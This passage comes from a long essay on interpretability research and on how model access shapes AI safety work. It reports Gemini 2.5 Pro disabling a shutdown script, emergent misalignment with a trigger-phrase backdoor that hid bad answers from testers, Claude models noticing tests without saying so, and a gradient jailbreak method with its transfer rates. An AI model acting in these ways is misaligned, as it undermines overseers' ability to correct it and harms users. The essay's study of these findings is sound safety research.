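where the score is how strongly the model prefers the right verb and the baseline is the score with everything averaged. If the full model scores 4, the baseline is 0 and the circuit scores 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. They also checked that averaging the circuit itself removed the preference.

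Measuring neurons before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When researchers also used a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 were enough for nearly perfect scores. Sparse autoencoders did about as well. The task was choosing between a singular and a plural verb, which is simple, so researchers should not expect the circuit for a lie to be this small. But neurons and autoencoders were compared on the same task, and the supposed advantage of autoencoder features mostly disappeared.

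Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the boldest case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped write *Zoom In*, which introduced many people to the idea that neurons store overlapping concepts. Its evidence included a car detector that seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing the car there to recover later. When he looked again in October 2026, he found no later neuron that recovers it. He says that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

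He also gives a new explanation for neurons that seem to have several meanings, which is that one meaning can develop from another. In one language model, a neuron first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and eventually the phrase "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

The share of neurons that researchers can understand has varied enormously:

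| When | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Whether a person could quickly find a clear explanation | 35% of neurons, or 60% after a change in the model's design |
| 2023 | A score out of 14 for neurons in a one-layer model | The median neuron scored 0 |
| 2023 | Automated explanations, by the most generous measure | About 1.7% of neurons |
| 2026 | Whether a neuron has one main job, counting its positive and negative activations separately | About 90% |

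The 2022 figures are from *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, and the others are from Cammarata. The models, the method and the definition of success all changed between these tests, so there is probably no single reason that neurons went from mostly uninterpretable to mostly interpretable. Cammarata warns that the 90% is preliminary and depends on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. If he is roughly right, much of the problem that sparse autoencoders were meant to solve was an artefact of poor tools.

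Researchers had usually described neurons by what activates them, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows how this could mislead people. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and also for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated except that in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", which an automated description of the neuron doesn't mention. When Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output, they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

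In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons in a Qwen model. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they tested raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that a researcher can ignore most neurons most of the time.

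inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the second test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share of neurons a model needs for each word falls with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have many more neurons, so the largest needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Anyone who has to read the explanation will care more about the number than the share. An average error also says little about rare behaviour, because a model could lose its response to one dangerous request in a million and the average would hardly move.

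The theory is also disputed. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that overlapping concepts among neurons would create too much noise, but still expects something like superposition in the shared channel that carries information between layers. Researchers often apply sparse autoencoders to that channel, so the tool could be reasonable there even if it is wrong for neurons. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, says that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the results hold for those companies' private models.

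Using neurons has not solved the practical problem either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had similarly done worse than methods trained on labelled examples. Studying neurons did help explain why attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge often fail. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

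### The pragmatic turn and Ngo's objection

Google DeepMind's team had once hoped to work out everything a network does. Its disappointment with autoencoders led it to propose, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They may explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that tests what they think they have learned. If they can't find one, they should usually move on.

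The team studied one of its examples without any tools for looking inside a model. Researchers had found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Insisting on sparse autoencoders to study the same behaviour might have taken months.

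The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments on the essay that asking how each project will pay off steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. He would also find it strange to judge them by what they could deliver in ten years, roughly the team's time frame. He worried that much of AI safety had given up on understanding intelligence at all.

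Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress in the world comes from the piecemeal work that Ngo was criticising. Ngo then clarified that he didn't think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He thought principled research was more reliably good, while the effects of piecemeal work were hard to predict and might be harmful. The essay concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and says that some researchers should do it. The disagreement is largely about how many, and the team suspects that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it.

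The history in earlier sections partly supports each side. Wilson built his cloud chamber because he was curious about the weather, and the photographs that made it important to physicists came sixteen years later, so a two-week limit would have worked against him. But Wilson, Newton and Darwin were chosen as examples because they succeeded, and curious people who found nothing are mostly forgotten. Regnault's work on thermometers favours the pragmatists, because he got further by checking whether the instruments agreed than he could have by observing how evenly the mercury rose.

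Ngo is more convincing than Google DeepMind about how people choose what to study, but Google DeepMind is more convincing about how they should check what they find. Researchers could have studied sparse autoencoders throughout 2024 out of pure curiosity and still compared them with linear probes in the first month.

Practice has moved towards the pragmatists' approach. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had also turned from its long-term attempt to explain whole networks towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about the models, which are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their written reasoning may catch less. Companies also increasingly need to find out why a model misbehaved.

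### How the predictions have fared

The theory-first prediction fits this record best. Researchers have collected millions of features, yet in late 2026 they were still arguing about whether to study features or neurons, a very basic question. Sharkey had already described the field as in crisis over it. But the latest progress on the question came more from better measurements than from a new theory. Arora and colleagues measured neurons at a different point, and Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs as well as inputs. If their results hold up for larger models and harder tasks, researchers will have used tools to answer much of a basic question, which would be unexpected on the theory-first view.

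Dyson's prediction is harder to judge. Researchers using autoencoders soon found surprises, such as the features for known and unknown people, but nobody has counted surprises per paper over time. The tool's origin doesn't fit his view, because researchers built it in response to the theory of superposition, much as physicists built LIGO because of general relativity. The theory may turn out to be wrong about neurons, in which case a better comparison would be Michelson, who built excellent instruments to detect an ether that doesn't exist.

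Galison's prediction that techniques outlast theories has held up fairly well. Researchers switched off neurons before anyone talked about superposition, and Cammarata's allies still do so, though they reject superposition as an explanation. Sparse autoencoders have also survived doubts about the theory behind them. The groups that moved away from them did so mainly because the autoencoders performed badly, not because anyone had disproved the theory.

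His picture of separate traditions of proof fits interpretability less well. Early work on autoencoders relied on striking features, as cloud-chamber physicists relied on striking photographs, and critics responded with statistics, but the critics were often the same people who had done the early work. Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, helped run both Google DeepMind's autoencoder programme and the tests that turned the team against the approach. Physicists who had spent a career on cloud chambers could not have switched to counters so easily.

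Researchers can't yet test Hacking's prediction. The finding that some Claude models can tell when they are being tested, and don't always say so, is a good candidate to last because several methods support it. Most claims about individual features lack such support, and researchers haven't followed enough claims of either kind for long enough to compare how often they fail.

The prediction that research topics follow convenience can't be confirmed without a count of the models and methods used, which is missing. The rush into autoencoders after 2023 seems to fit the prediction, since they came with a theory, free downloads and a score that was easy to improve. But Google DeepMind's own team decided to work on other things in 2025, when its Gemma Scope autoencoders were still free. Convenience may have helped attract researchers, but it wasn't enough to keep them after autoencoders performed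 worse than a linear probe.

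## What access to models has led researchers to study

Researchers can use free autoencoders only on models whose activations they can read, and hardly anyone outside the companies can read those of the strongest models. So access may shape AI safety research at least as much as software does. Comparing research on open and closed models is a poor test of this, because the models also differ in other ways. Two studies of older sciences avoid this problem because the research material already existed, and only its price and the rules for using it changed.

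### Cheaper mice and cheaper satellite images

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of engineered mice: Cre-lox mice, in which biologists can switch off a gene in chosen tissues, and Onco mice, which carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains that academics had to buy costly licences and report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that let academics fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee instead.

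*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied more than 2,000 kinds of laboratory mice. The DuPont agreements covered about a tenth of them. Biologists who use a mouse normally cite the article that first described it, so citations show who used each mouse and what for. The paper compared the change in citations for DuPont's mice with the change for other mice, which had not become easier to get.

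Citations to DuPont's mice rose relative to citations to the other mice, and most of the additional citations came from people or institutions that had not cited the same mouse before. The topics also changed. Articles that cite a mouse usually introduce fewer new keywords each year, as researchers return to the same topics, but the number of new keywords for DuPont's mice rose again after 1999.

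The kind of research that grew depended on what the old rules had prevented. Few academics had been able to get Cre-lox mice, and citations to these mice rose in basic research journals. Onco mice had been available, but researchers needed separate licences as they moved towards practical uses, and citations to Onco mice rose in applied journals. Some of the Onco increase might have come from researchers who had used the mice without a proper licence and could now admit it. That wouldn't explain the Cre-lox increase very well, since few laboratories had those mice before the rules changed.

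The second study concerns Landsat, a NASA programme that has photographed the Earth from satellites since 1972. A private operator took it over in 1985, charged $4,400 an image and banned buyers from sharing. In 1995 the government took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images freely. A typical study needed about six images, so the cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

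Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, matched about 24,000 publications to the places they studied, dividing the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across. By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with far fewer clear images than others. Cheaper access should matter most where there were plenty of good images to buy, so they compared blocks with above-average coverage against the rest:

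| Outcome for a block in a given year | Change relative to poorly covered blocks |
|---|---|
| Number of papers | About three times as many |
| Number of highly cited papers | About six times as many |
| Chance of at least one paper | Up by about half |

The sixfold increase is the least certain, because highly cited papers were so rare: about two a year for every thousand blocks.

Growth was fastest among scientists in poorer countries and at lower-ranked universities. Allowing for how much they published, newcomers were 15% more likely than established users to study a place nobody had studied with Landsat. They also introduced more new words per paper (2.49 against 1.73). One example is research on freshwater snails that spread disease in China's Sichuan province, which Western scientists might well have ignored. Nagaraj and colleagues present these differences as descriptive because they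 have no comparison group for them.

Cheaper access brought in new researchers and new subjects in both cases. But the Landsat result also shows the streetlight effect, because research grew most in places that already had good satellite images.

### Questions that each level of access allows

The level of access to an AI model limits which experiments researchers can do and how many people can do them. The table has a separate row for fine-tuning services, which let customers retrain a model without seeing its internals.

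| Access | A question it allows | A question it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Does the model help with a dangerous request if the user disguises it? | How close did it come to helping when it refused? |
| Grey-box, with word probabilities | How close did it come to helping? | What inside the model made it refuse? |
| Fine-tuning service | Does training on one task change behaviour on others? | Which internal values did the training change? |
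| De facto white-box | Does the model behave worse when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested? | Does the result hold when others repeat it after the company has withdrawn the model? |
| White-box | How easily could someone with a copy remove the safeguards? | Which of the original training examples taught the model a bad habit? |
| Outside-the-box only | Did the developers train against the model's written reasoning? | How does the model respond to a new prompt? |

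Moving from black-box to grey-box access can matter a lot. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry" 97% of the time and "Sure" 3% of the time. A black-box tester who tries 20 times has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of seeing only refusals. A grey-box tester, who can see the model's output probabilities, sees the 3% on the first attempt. If a million people sent that request, about 30,000 would get an answer beginning with "Sure."

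### Emergent misalignment

Access to a fine-tuning service led to a surprising finding in AI safety. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. When asked about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis, or suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on eight questions chosen to show the effect, while the original GPT-4o never did.

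Whether training on insecure code makes a model misaligned appears to depend on the requests as well as the code. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for it for a computer security class. That model behaved almost normally. The difference must have come from what the requests implied about the assistant, which was deceiving the user in one case and helping in the other. In a further experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

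The group didn't need GPT-4o's weights or activations for this, because they could upload examples to OpenAI's service and question the retrained model it gave them. But they did need a strong model. The same training had almost no effect on the smaller GPT-4o mini, and a weaker effect on the best open model they tried, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. With only small open models, they might easily have missed the effect.

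Betley and colleagues also couldn't look inside GPT-4o to see what had changed. Researchers who wanted to find out used open models, but first had to make the effect stronger in them. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues did this in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by replacing the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to try dangerous sports. The resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers made sense, compared with 67% for the earlier open model. The team also produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters.

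They also found that a tiny change to a model was enough. Instead of retraining all its weights, they added a small component called a rank-1 adapter to one layer:

new output = Wx + b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …)

W is the layer's original grid of weights, which stays fixed, and x is the list of incoming activations. Training sets only the lists a and b. The sum in brackets is a single number, so the adapter can only shift the output along one direction, b, by a larger or smaller amount. In a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, training sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Researchers can then check which inputs make the shift large, which would be impractical if training had altered every weight slightly.

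In a companion study, the same group identified a direction associated with misalignment in one retrained model and removed it from the activations of others. This greatly reduced the bad behaviour, even in models trained on different bad advice. The research had thus moved beyond describing how a retrained model behaves to studying what different kinds of bad training have in common.

By 2026 researchers were asking why training on a narrow harmful task produces a model that behaves badly in general, when it could produce one that behaves badly only on that task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules, looking for one that taught the narrow task equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They found no convincing examples. They also found that a model's activations on a test question, recorded before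 the harmful training, could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Recording activations requires access to the model's internals, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

OpenAI's researchers could study emergent misalignment without open weights because they had access to GPT-4o's activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that largely controlled the effect. They also showed that training on a few hundred good examples could restore normal behaviour. Open weights let people outside OpenAI study the same question at about the same time.

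### The gap between open and closed models

Outsiders can do their most detailed experiments only on open models, so it matters how far these trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

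These figures depend on the date because the gap grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The gap also varies by subject. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. In cybersecurity, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in October (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

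Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months where the test questions are public, but by eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, which would explain at least some of the difference. All these figures exclude any models the companies have built but not released.

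But the delay in safety research is often much longer than any of these figures, because researchers don't usually study the best open model. Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons, published in November 2026, used Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. Size is probably one reason. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 2,200 gigabytes at two bytes each. The weights alone would fill 28 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, while the smallest Llama 3.1 needs 16 gigabytes and fits on one. Anyone may download Ergo, but few university laboratories can run it, much less retrain it. Services such as NDIF, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built alongside their library, reduce this problem by letting researchers experiment remotely on large open models.

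Shone and Dunlap work at Anthropic, so lack of access to a stronger model is almost certainly not why they chose Llama. Using an open model lets other people check the results and doesn't reveal company secrets. Restricted access therefore can't be the whole reason that researchers study small, old models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A few outsiders have recently gained much deeper access to closed models than the black-box access that was still common among evaluators in January 2026. On 15 October Anthropic said that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. OpenAI followed in November, with agreements that it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ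 in who controls what the public learns:

| Evaluators | Access | Who publishes | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | METR | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | Evaluators, with more limited rights | Depends on the agreement |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | Each evaluator | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

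Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the terms for METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) likewise stresses that Anthropic has no veto.

Anthropic's right to redact turned out to matter more than its lack of a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and produced the estimate that helped to change the AI Futures Project's forecasts. It gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose when evidence had been redacted and whether a conclusion depended on it. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

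This leaves readers worse off than the physicists who complained about analysing film from someone else's bubble chamber, because the physicists at least had the film. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about ambiguous evidence they can't see. That's still much better than trusting Anthropic's own judgement, and METR could not have studied the question without inside access. The speed of a company's research depends on its staff, computers and unpublished results, and nobody can learn much about these by prompting a finished model.

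Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests are harder to arrange inside a company than expertise, because other groups can't rerun an experiment on a model they aren't allowed to use. In September, Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In the announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. Huo (2026) reports similar doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

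The mice and Landsat studies give a reason to doubt that these agreements will broaden research much. In both studies, most of the broadening came from newcomers, who could take part because anyone could fill in the form for the mice or afford the Landsat images. Anthropic and OpenAI chose a handful of established organisations. Those organisations will probably learn things that nobody else could, but the agreements are unlikely to bring in newcomers with unfamiliar questions.

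### Whether findings carry over

Restricted access does much less damage if findings on open models usually hold for closed ones. Outsiders could then work on Qwen or Llama as biologists work on mice, and companies could apply the results. If findings often fail to hold, much published safety research may have little relevance to the models people use most.

Models of similar ability can have very different safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on a test in which China's GLM-5.2 came within a few months of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but did not refuse any of the risky ones. A researcher who wants to know how refusal works in Claude would learn very little from a model that doesn't refuse, though GLM-5.2 might be a good substitute for studying how models write code.

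The best direct test is of jailbreaks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues looked for strings of text that make a model comply when a user adds them to a harmful request. They began with a meaningless string and used gradients to find word changes that would make the model more likely to start its answer with "Sure, here is." They kept the best change and repeated the process hundreds of times. This takes white-box access, so they did it on small open models. They then tried the finished strings on closed models, and counted a request as successful if any of several strings worked:

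| Closed model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 87% |
| PaLM 2 | 66% |
| Claude 1 | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 47% |
| Claude 2 | 2% |

The same discovery carried over very well to one closed model and hardly at all to another. Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 was vulnerable partly because one of their open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT conversations and so resembled it. The two Claude models came from the same company less than six months apart, which suggests that small differences in training can matter more than a general gap in ability. These are all old models, though, and an attack is a demanding test of whether a discovery carries over, because companies try to block attacks but have no reason to stop a model from storing facts in the same way as Llama.

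Emergent misalignment is more encouraging because it appeared in both GPT-4o and open models from several companies, and in both cases researchers could control it with a direction in the activations. But this is one famous finding, and findings that failed to carry over to other models would be less likely to become famous.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a representative sample of interpretability findings from open models also holds on a private one, though the companies easily could. Their staff could repeat 50 published experiments on a private model and report how many worked. An embedded evaluator should choose the 50 so that the company couldn't pick flattering ones. If 40 worked, the true share of findings that hold would probably be between 67% and 89%, which would be enough to reject the view that outsiders are mostly wasting their time. The company would also reveal little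 that a competitor could use.

### Access and the predictions

The prediction that researchers study what is convenient fits the evidence here better than it did for autoencoders. The mice and Landsat studies show that changing the terms of access can change what scientists study, even without a new invention. Emergent misalignment is a smaller example. Researchers with access to a fine-tuning service described the behaviour, and researchers with access to model weights looked for its cause. But to explain why Anthropic's staff study Llama, the prediction must also account for what researchers can afford to run and are free to publish.

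Dyson's prediction also gets some support. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to customers in August 2024, and Betley's group reported their result six months later. No theory had led them to look for it. They found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. To check that it was surprising, they asked other researchers to rate how unexpected they found each item in a list of possible results that included the real ones. The researchers rated the real ones highly unexpected. This is close to the test Dyson's prediction needs, though it covers only one discovery.

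Emergent misalignment has also held up, which fits Hacking's prediction that a finding will last when unrelated methods agree on it. Researchers have produced it with different training data and in models from different companies, and have found it in what models write and in their activations. This work has not settled why training favours the broadly bad solution, which supports the theory-first prediction. But researchers would have had no reason to ask why if a paying customer hadn't been able to retrain OpenAI's model on bad code and then talk to it about something else.
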